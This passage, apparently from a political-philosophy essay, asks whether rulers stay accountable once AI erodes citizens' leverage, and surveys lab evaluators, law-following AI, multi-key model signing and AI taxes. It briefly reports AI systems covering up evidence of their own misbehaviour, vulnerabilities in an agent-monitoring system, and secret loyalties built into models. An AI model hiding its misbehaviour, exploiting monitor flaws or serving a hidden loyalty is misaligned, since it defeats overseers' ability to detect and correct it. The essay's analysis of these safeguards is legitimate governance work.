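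### The argument that it can

Waldron holds, against Fearon, that an agent owes his principal an account even when she has no means of punishing him. If government is the people's business, it remains theirs when they can no longer hurt the ruler by striking, so he still has a duty to answer to them. But that duty can temper inequality only if the ruler accepts it and acts on it.

Kolodny's book helps to explain why such a ruler might stand in a different relation to his subjects. According to the passages that Pettit quotes, greater power puts one person above another when at least one of these things happens:

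- **Exercise:** the stronger person uses the power.
- **Endorsement:** the stronger person welcomes the difference in power, exploits it (for instance by accepting gifts meant to placate him), wants the weaker person to submit, or wants others to think more highly of him because of it.
- **Submission:** the weaker person fears the power, feels grateful when the stronger person uses it kindly or leaves it unused, or behaves as if she had these feelings.

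Kolodny does not apply this list to rulers who have escaped their citizens' leverage, so what follows is inferred from his text. The president uses the power of his office every day to direct the police or set policy. He also has the power to escape the rules of his office by ignoring a court or an election. If he always obeys, he never exercises this power to escape. If he also takes no pleasure in it and never takes advantage of having it, he does not endorse it. The power to escape might then not make anyone his inferior, while the accountability he accepts tempers the power of his office.

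Another passage that Pettit quotes supports this reading. Kolodny requires that everyone subject to great power have an equal opportunity to influence it, but he writes that this can rest on the powerful being disposed to use their power "only in ways that respect Equal Influence". Pettit takes him to mean a disposition that nothing forces on them, though Kolodny might mean one that good institutions maintain. On a generous reading, a president could meet even this demanding condition by good conduct alone.

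Submission is a serious problem for the positive argument, because the president's good conduct cannot stop people from fearing him. A reporter may soften a story because the courts can protect her only as long as he lets them. When a president loses an election in a stable democracy, few people thank him for not using the army to stay in office. If everyone knew he could have stayed, many would feel relieved and grateful, and Kolodny counts gratitude for unused power as a sign of inferiority. Pettit points out that if the weaker person can end her subordination by refusing to submit, she seems to have a moral reason to become indifferent or defiant. That would be a lot to ask of a reporter who has good reason to be afraid.

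Hiding the president's power from the public would not solve this problem. Valliere, drawing on Kolodny's book, argues that people who discovered a past inequality of power would still complain about the time before they knew of it. If Ana learned that for ten years nobody could have made a minister obey her tribunal, she could reasonably object to her position during those years, even though she hadn't been worried at the time.

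A ruler can also endorse a power he never uses. A president who did not want to be able to escape the courts would try to give up that ability, perhaps by handing command of some of the machines to a body he does not control. One who obeys every ruling but blocks every such proposal evidently values the power he is not using. The positive argument therefore best fits a ruler who is trying to make his accountability no longer depend on his goodwill.

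### Three test cases

#### A monarch who answers every petition

A monarch might read every petition, reply with reasons and correct his mistakes, even though nobody can make him do this and he could stop at any time.

A ruler's reasons for answering petitions matter. Waldron's patrimonial king, who regards the realm as his own, may think he answers only to God for how he treats his subjects. He could say with King David, "Against thee, thee only, have I sinned", and still answer petitions conscientiously without believing that he owed the petitioners anything. A different king might send exactly the same replies because he thinks he is conducting the petitioners' business and that they are entitled to know how it is going.

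The king who believes he owes his subjects an answer shows them more regard than the other king does. On Kolodny's view, this is a real gain, because unequal regard is a form of inferiority. But he has just as much power over them, and they cannot tell from his letters which sort of king he is. The heir who inherits his power may not share his belief. If later kings felt bound by a convention of answering petitions, their subjects would have something more lasting, but they still could not enforce it.

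#### A court that depends on the defendant's machines

Suppose an independent judge, applying a public law, orders the head of an AI company to stop using a system that screens benefit claimants. But the company's machines freeze bank accounts, guard buildings and do most police work, and the head of the company can tell them to ignore any court order, though he has never done so.

This arrangement is better than the monarch's because someone other than the defendant decides whether he has done wrong, and he cannot choose which complaints the court hears. However, rulings still take effect only if he obeys them. He might obey thousands that matter little to him and disobey only the one that would take the machines away from him, so his record of obedience is poor evidence of what he would do in the most important case. Judges who understand this may avoid giving orders he would refuse, and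 the court could then have a perfect record of compliance because it no longer ordered anything important.

Pettit compares laws to antibodies, which make a person immune to a disease just by being in her blood. He means that laws can protect people from domination even if nobody knows it. The comparison works only for laws that restrain the powerful, and a law doesn't protect the claimants if the defendant can stop its enforcement.

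Pettit adds that social norms, or the prospect of being slighted or shunned, can sometimes restrain the rich without the law. If the head of the company would lose his friends' respect by defying the court, and would hate that, he is not entirely free to end his accountability at will. But only his friends would be holding him to it, and the claimants would have to hope that those friends cared about them.

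#### A ruler bound by a system that nobody can change

Suppose an earlier generation built an enforcement system that carries out court orders and election results, and neither the ruler nor the subjects can alter it. A strike would hurt nobody and the subjects have no other leverage, but the ruler still cannot escape accountability. This is a counterexample to the premise that a superior can end accountability at will whenever subjects lack leverage. Accountability needs some obstacle that the superior cannot remove, and leverage is only one kind.

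The system tempers the ruler's power, but it might give the subjects a new superior. On Kolodny's view, the machine can't be that superior, because only natural persons can be superiors. Builders who have died probably can't be either, since, as Pettit reports, subordination arises only between people in "genuine relationships". But living builders who had kept a secret way to control the system would be the superiors of everyone, including the ruler.

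For republicans, the danger is wider, because any agent can dominate. Pettit defines an agent as a system that reliably pursues a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its picture of its surroundings. He is not writing about AI, but some machines could fit that definition. The lifeguards in his example, who follow ready-made plans for a few emergencies, would still dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who may swim. By the same reasoning, an enforcement system that only locked a defeated president out of his command would have little scope to mistreat anyone. If it also decided what counts as a fair hearing, in situations its builders never imagined, it would have a great deal of scope to do so, and nobody could overrule it.

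An unchangeable system also preserves its builders' mistakes. If the builders had left foreign-born citizens off the electoral roll, no majority could ever add them, and the ruler would remain accountable only to the citizens on the roll.

### Every enforcer could refuse

According to the regress objection, the negative argument would apply to all accountability, because each enforcer needs another enforcer behind it. Courts rely on the police to carry out their orders, and the police may need help from the army if a ruler resists, but officers and soldiers can refuse. If accountability tempers power only when nobody could break it, it has never tempered any power, and Ana is no better placed in the most stable democracy than under a despot.

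Kolodny also argues that if the People serve as a check on the state and want to harm somebody, they only have to lift the check, and the state will do it for them. Pettit answers that the People may have no joint plan for lifting it, just as drivers who follow the rules of the road have no joint plan for abandoning them.

The same answer meets most of the regress objection. In a working democracy, every officer and soldier could stop enforcing court orders, but the prime minister could not make them all stop. That is enough for the negative argument, which requires only that the superior be unable to end accountability at will.

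However, this requirement is too easy to meet. Suppose three executives could end a country's elections by agreeing to do so. None of them could do it alone, so no individual can end accountability at will, but their subjects are hardly better off than they would be under one despot. Pettit's own example suggests why. A person walks into a café and finds that the customers are hostile racists. Pettit says the group dominates her if each customer knows that the others would back him if he taunted her or told her to leave. Likewise, if each executive knows that the other two would join in ending elections, the three already hold that power together before they agree to use it.

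### How many people would have to agree?

The example of the executives suggests asking how many people would have to agree to end accountability, and how independent their interests are. The answer is a matter of degree, which both sides of the dispute can accommodate. *Being Free, Feeling Free* (Laborde, 2024) describes the republican view that people are unfree if they face a risk of arbitrary interference, and that risk can be large or small. Accountability can also temper inequality partly rather than fully.

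Suppose four people could end elections only if they all agreed, and each is willing in one year out of ten. If each decides independently, all four are willing in only one year in 10,000. Treating each year as independent of the others, the chance of this happening at least once in 50 years is about 0.5 per cent. If all four owe their fortunes to the same company and are always willing in the same years, the chance is over 99 per cent, the same as if one of them could decide alone.

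The number of people who must agree to end accountability matters for more than safety. Pettit argues that being under someone's power is objectionable however unlikely he is to use it. A ruler who needs nobody's agreement holds all the power to end accountability. If he needs the agreement of a thousand people with different interests, he and each of them hold very little of that power.

This way of counting can mislead because it is usually easier to get people to stand aside than to help. If ending elections required ten engineers to act and ten thousand soldiers to do nothing, counting the soldiers would overstate how well they protect the public.

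It also matters who the thousand people are. If they all own AI systems and none are ordinary citizens, each owner has a share of a power that no ordinary citizen has. The owners would resemble a higher caste, and Kolodny counts each member of a higher caste as a superior. Spreading the power to end elections among a thousand owners could therefore save citizens from a despot but still leave them with a thousand superiors. To avoid that, ordinary citizens would have to be among the people whose agreement is necessary.

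### When others do the enforcing

Rival companies, foreign governments or generals might still be able to punish a ruler after ordinary citizens had lost their leverage, and they might do so for the citizens' sake. But the citizens might then be subordinate to whoever could punish the ruler. Kolodny's defence of representative government relies on the principle, which Sharp calls supersession, that people are subordinate to whoever controls their superior. On this principle, if five heads of AI companies could remove a president whenever they thought he was mistreating people, the people would be subordinate to the five, at least to the extent that the five controlled the president.

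But most accountability already depends on other people to enforce it. Voters, for example, rely on officers to remove a defeated president who refuses to leave. Outside enforcement tempers subordination to the extent that the enforcers carry out the subjects' judgment, and shifts it to the enforcers to the extent that they substitute their own. Officers who remove any president who loses an election are carrying out the voters' judgment, while company heads who decide for themselves which presidents deserve to go are substituting their own. Many cases lie in between, because even conscientious officers may have to decide whether an election was fair.

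Supersession also assumes that somebody is clearly in control. Sharp doubts that anybody is in real democracies, since voters and representatives each have power over the other. Among rivals who can all punish one another, there may also be nobody clearly in control. Each rival would then find it harder to become everyone's master, though citizens would still be beneath the whole group.

Waldron argues that in a system with several layers of accountability, the people in the middle have both a right to hold officials to account and a duty to do so, owed to the people on whose behalf the officials ultimately act. A parliamentary committee that fails to question a general has wronged the voters, but a rival who stops punishing a ruler because it no longer benefits him has broken no promise. An enforcer who accepts such a duty is better for the subjects than one who acts out of rivalry. But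 if the subjects cannot punish the enforcer either, they depend on his conscience as they would on the president's.

Rules that let subjects start a case could give them a larger part in accountability. Suppose Ana could file a complaint that obliged an independent body to investigate the minister and publish its findings, and other states had agreed to act on those findings. She could not enforce anything, but she would have decided that the minister must answer, and he would be answering to her as well as to those states. If the states acted only when they chose to, she would be more like a beneficiary of someone else's arrangement.

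Enforcement can be worth having even when it moves subordination without reducing it. For example, five rivals who watch a president might stop the president from starving or imprisoning people. On Kolodny's view, this would help to meet people's claims to improvement and against invasion, but would leave their complaint about inferiority largely unaddressed.

### While leverage is declining

If citizens lose leverage, they may lose it over decades, and in some parts of life before others. The negative argument is more plausible as a claim about degrees, on which the inequality grows more objectionable as fewer people could block an attempt to end accountability, or as their interests converge. Read strictly, the argument implies that accountability can go on tempering power until the day a ruler becomes able to end it at will, and then stops. This is hard to believe, since it implies that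 thousands of generals willing to refuse orders could retire without making any difference until the last one left.

On this version, citizens can have a complaint before any ruler has disobeyed a court, even if the ruler has a good record. Suppose a government plans to replace its police commanders with an AI system that takes orders from one minister. Even if citizens trusted the minister completely, they could object that many people can refuse an unlawful order now and only one could after the change. They would also have reason to object early, while they still have the leverage to back a demand for safeguards.

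The positive argument gives rulers a reason to keep holding hearings, publishing their reasons and answering complaints as the threat behind these practices weakens, because the practices show people that they are still owed answers. It also gives rulers a reason to surrender the power to escape accountability before they get used to having it. But a ruler could misuse the argument by claiming that citizens have nothing to complain about as long as he obeys the courts.

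Citizens would find it hard to know how much they were relying on the ruler's character. While they have strong leverage, they learn little about him from his obedience to the courts, because even a ruler who despised the courts would obey. As their leverage weakens, his obedience becomes better evidence that he accepts a duty to answer, but they are also less able to do anything about him if he does not.

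## What could enforce accountability if citizens lose their leverage

If citizens can't count on a ruler's character, they need something else that stops him from ignoring a court or an election, or punishes him if he does. The usefulness of any substitute depends on who holds it, whether AI controllers can take it away, and whether it would still work after full automation. Ordinary people hold the power to strike, and rulers have found it hard to abolish, but it would be worthless if machines did all the work.

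### Researchers who could stop working

Few people know how to train a leading AI model, and a company that loses a good research team may fall behind its rivals. Researchers therefore have leverage over a company's leaders that users lack. OpenAI's staff used this leverage in 2023 when they helped bring back Sam Altman.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI might soon automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to a rough count that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee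 Open Letter*, 9.8 per cent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI, and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind.

The statement shows that many insiders are worried, but it gives little evidence of how much leverage they have. Nobody threatened to stop work, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, according to akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication. Fear for their careers is one obvious reason, though there may be others.

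Employees also have information. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But it protects mainly employees who handle the most serious safety risks, and only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or an appropriate person inside the company. The law would not protect an engineer who told a newspaper that a chatbot was manipulating its users. In the EU, general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

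Telling a private safety organisation is also risky. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Either way, employees who saw the dismissals have more reason to keep quiet.

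Automated research would erode employees' leverage, though perhaps not steadily. If AI does nine of the ten steps needed to improve a model and people do the tenth, those people could halt the work by refusing, so each may have more leverage than before. But once AI can do the tenth step tolerably well, the company can keep working through a strike, even if people still do that step better. Nolan notes that by June, Anthropic's models were writing most of the code the company adopted. This suggests that its researchers' leverage may not last, though it does not show that Anthropic could do without them.

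While employees' leverage lasts, it belongs to a small group of highly paid people, many of whom own shares in their employers. Citizens cannot make them use it for the public, though they may choose to.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly an employee's access, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or would help people misuse its models. Evaluators can see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

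The companies and the evaluators then had to settle who would control those conclusions. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Yet as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

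On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, office space, company computers and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November.

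| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | A risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Tests of models, including attempts to make them misbehave | At an early stage, with more limited access than METR |
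| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

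In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that OpenAI's agreements with evaluators fall well short of what Altman promised. They are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read the staff's internal messages, and no evaluator will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, so readers at least know where to look.

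Evaluators may also be less independent of companies that pay them. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and own no shares in the company they examine. But it pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that no one who does significant other business with a developer should be its embedded evaluator. METR is in a better position because it has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

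These evaluators do find faults. In October METR reported that its three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents had found several new vulnerabilities. In the model of a minister who weighs misuse against the risk of removal, evaluators raise the chance that someone discovers the misuse, but this deters the minister only if someone can then act on the discovery.

Both companies chose their evaluators and entered these arrangements voluntarily, so they can let the arrangements lapse. Ending them early would look bad, and an evaluator could resign and say why. A law requiring audits would take that choice away, though a government that no longer feared its citizens could repeal it. Users and the people whom AI systems judge do not appoint the evaluators and cannot tell them what to investigate.

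Evaluation would still have a point under automation, but evaluators would depend more on AI to read vast records that other AI systems had helped to produce. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. An evaluator who had to use the company's models to look for such evidence would struggle to find it.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who could refuse a ruler's unlawful orders, perhaps those systems could refuse instead. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors propose that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. For example, an agent asked to spy on a judge would have to refuse, as a human official should. The paper contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which would break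 the law for whoever commands them.

Earlier proposals of this kind often required programmers to translate statutes into computer code. O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that language models can already read and reason about laws written in ordinary language. They propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without treating them as legal persons, and that governments use only agents designed to fulfil those duties.

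Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and conduct that Anthropic wants its models to have. Seizing power illegitimately used to take many people's cooperation, so Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the many hands needed and refuse to help, even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people are gaining it by a fair process, whether it remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether they are acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control is among the few things the constitution forbids absolutely.

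The two approaches would handle some cases differently. A ruler who controlled parliament might pass a law cancelling the next election, and an agent that only followed statutes would then help him. An agent using Claude's broader test could refuse, as could one that also followed a constitution the ruler had no power to amend. But a broader test leaves more to the model's judgment, and whoever trains the model shapes that judgment. For example, a company could teach its model to regard any tax on AI as illegitimate.

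#### Retraining

A more basic objection is that whoever trains the system can retrain it. If a general wants obedient drones and controls their software, he can replace a model that refuses with one that doesn't.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may stop helping if Anthropic itself is guilty of extreme misconduct, but it should not resist retraining or shutdown even then. Anthropic has a good reason for this rule, because a model that resisted correction would be very dangerous if its values turned out to be wrong. The constitution covers only the models that Anthropic offers for general use, so it does not guarantee that a specialised model would also refuse to help.

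One option is to require several parties to consent to training. The chips that run police and military systems could be built to accept only models digitally signed by a minimum number of keyholders. Suppose there are five keyholders: a court, the legislature, the developer, an inspector appointed by opposition parties, and an assembly of citizens chosen by lot. If a new model needs four signatures, a ruler must win over four keyholders to install one that obeys him.

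Requiring four of five keyholders to sign a change would let any two of them block it, even if it were an urgent repair. In general, if a change needs k of n signatures, any n − k + 1 keyholders can block it. If only three signatures were required, it would take three keyholders to block a repair, but the ruler would also need only three allies to make a change. This scheme comes closer than an unchangeable enforcement system to letting people correct mistakes without letting one person escape control.

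The scheme would also need people to inspect the machines, because someone could build a secret loyalty into a model before anyone signs it, or make chips that ignore the signatures. A ruler with his own chip factory and data centres might not need the keyholders at all. Still, the scheme could survive full automation, because it relies on control over machines rather than the value of human work. Citizens would share in that control only if they chose some of the keyholders.

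#### Penalties for AI agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) suggests giving AI agents a reason to obey the law regardless of their training. Agents would act through "algorithmic corporations", run by AI and owned by identifiable people. A court could fine such a corporation, leaving its agents with less money and computing power to pursue their goals. It could also trace the agents' actions to the owners, who could not claim that nobody knew whose system had done the damage.

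That would help against a careless company, but much less against a ruler who commanded the machines that enforce court judgments, because he could protect his own agents from penalties.

### Rivals who check one another

People who control AI and need nothing from citizens may still have reason to fear each other. A company can refuse to serve a government, a government can stop a company from releasing a model, and a court or legislature can act against a ministry. Several of these checks operated in the United States in 2026.

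The Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic's refusal was a check on the state, but a weak one if another supplier would agree. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees saw that a refusal works best when every supplier joins it, and signed a letter headed "We Will Not Be Divided" that urged the two companies to resist the military's pressure.

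The government also restrained the companies. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan says the restrictions came with few rules and little transparency. Officials may have had good security reasons, but users could not easily assess them, so this check on the companies was also another unexplained decision that affected users.

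Different levels of government can also disagree, so a company that pleases the federal government may still face action from another authority. In the autumn, President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". In November, California sued OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state still has to prove these claims.

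#### Why rivals race, and why they collude

Competition can also put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both develop AI cautiously and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the cautious one gains nothing. Each company therefore has a reason to race, and they end up with 1 each instead of 3.

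AI companies could slow down together by making an agreement that someone can verify and enforce, and *Pacing the Frontier* calls on governments to prepare for one. But companies that can agree to slow down can also agree to keep prices high or stop competing over privacy. Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues.

Rivals can collude without a formal agreement. Two companies might secretly sell a government tools for watching its critics, each earning 10 a year. Either could expose the other and win customers worth 30, but the other would retaliate and both would lose the government's business. If each values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, silence is worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100, so neither has a reason to speak. If each values it at only 50 per cent, silence is worth 20, and exposure is worth more. Rivals are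 therefore more likely to protect each other if they are patient and expect to deal with each other for years.

Collusion is harder among many rivals with different interests, because any one of them may defect. Rivalry could survive full automation, but executives and officials, rather than citizens, would hold the power to punish.

### Taxes on AI and shares in its income

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers often charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend research into a tax on token use. At a rate of 10 per cent, the government would collect 10 cents for every dollar a customer spent on tokens. The tax would apply to final customers, but not to businesses that use AI to produce something else, to avoid discouraging investment.

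Each country would collect the tax on AI used within its borders, wherever the developer is based. Kenya, for example, would collect it when someone in Nairobi used a Californian company's chatbot. This would help countries that have no leading AI company to tax. Cloud computing firms, which run many developers' models, would count the tokens and report the tax due. If they could not verify the count from outside the model, they would charge a standard rate or, failing that, examine the model's internal records.

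Irwin and colleagues cite a formula for the most revenue that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of the economy:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxes reduce the work that people report. If ε is 1 and owners get 40 per cent of income, the maximum is 37.5 per cent of the economy. If owners get 90 per cent, it falls to about 9 per cent. A government would then need another source of revenue to keep its existing services.

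A token tax could provide some accountability, but Irwin and colleagues design the tax for an economy in which people are still the main consumers. If the owners of AI mostly traded with one another, a tax on final customers would raise little. People who ran models on their own computers would also be hard to tax.

The tax would not restore citizens' leverage either. It would give a government money to support people but no new reason to do so.

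#### Income that the state can stop paying

Citizens could receive their share of AI income as an equal annual payment from a public fund. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents such a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former colleagues sued, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend depended on the state's annual budget like any other spending. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising larger payments.

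Alaskans could punish politicians for cutting the dividend because they had the vote, not because they received the dividend. Without the vote, they could only have complained, and people who lived on the payment might have been afraid to do even that.

An income gives leverage only if its recipients can withhold something the payer needs. Voting shares would give citizens more leverage than a cash payment, particularly if citizens together held enough to dismiss the directors. A local community that owned a data centre's land and electricity supply could threaten not to renew the lease. But a ruler who commanded the police could seize the shares or the land. Money still helps citizens while their other powers last, since people with savings can better afford to hire a lawyer, go on strike or spend a day at a protest.

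*The Intelligence Curse* proposes delaying citizens' loss of leverage by building technologies that keep ordinary people economically useful. It predicts that material comfort alone would be insecure, and advises people to worry about "any arrangement where you have no power". Tools that make workers more productive could preserve leverage for years, but not after full automation, when there would be no workers left to assist.

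### Acting before leverage runs out

If citizens' leverage is shrinking, they can win better terms now than later. A legislature can refuse to pay for police robots unless several independent bodies control the software, and officers who would lose their jobs to the robots can support that condition. Once the robots are in service and one minister controls them, neither the legislature nor the officers have much to bargain with. Irwin and colleagues likewise want governments to adopt taxes on AI before those governments lose the incentive to help their citizens.

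However, the commitment problem remains, since a ruler may break a promise once he no longer fears a strike. Arrangements are most likely to last if they change who controls the machines, so that a ruler would need the help of people with different interests to break the promise. Dividing the keys to military software among such people might do this, but an ordinary statute guaranteeing elections would not.

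Arrangements that are hard to undo can also preserve mistakes. The US Constitution gives every state two senators, and under Article V no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. In 1790 the most populous state, Virginia, had about 13 times as many people as the least populous, Delaware. California now has more than 65 times as many as Wyoming. Article V also protected the import of slaves from amendment until 1808. In both cases, people with bargaining power at the time made their advantage hard to remove.

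Early rules on AI could do the same. Developers have far more influence over legislation than most users, and almost nobody knows what AI systems will look like in 20 years. A tax based on tokens might make no sense by then. Rules that today's companies helped to write might keep out better competitors, and people in countries without a leading AI company might have no say in the tax or the rules. If citizens will keep their leverage for another century or two, as Garfinkel's slow forecast allows, waiting to learn more would do little harm.

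This is a strong case against making detailed rules permanent. It is a weaker case against requiring several parties to agree before anyone takes control of police or military AI, because those parties could still revise everything else. The requirement could also be made easier to strengthen than to weaken. For example, a simple majority in parliament might be enough to add another party whose agreement is required, while removing one would take a large majority and a referendum.

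Expiry dates are less useful here than for ordinary laws. With one, the requirement would expire after, say, 20 years unless parliament renewed it, so citizens would have to win it again, possibly with much less leverage. A scheduled review that kept the requirement in force unless citizens voted to end it would avoid this, as long as citizens still had a meaningful vote.
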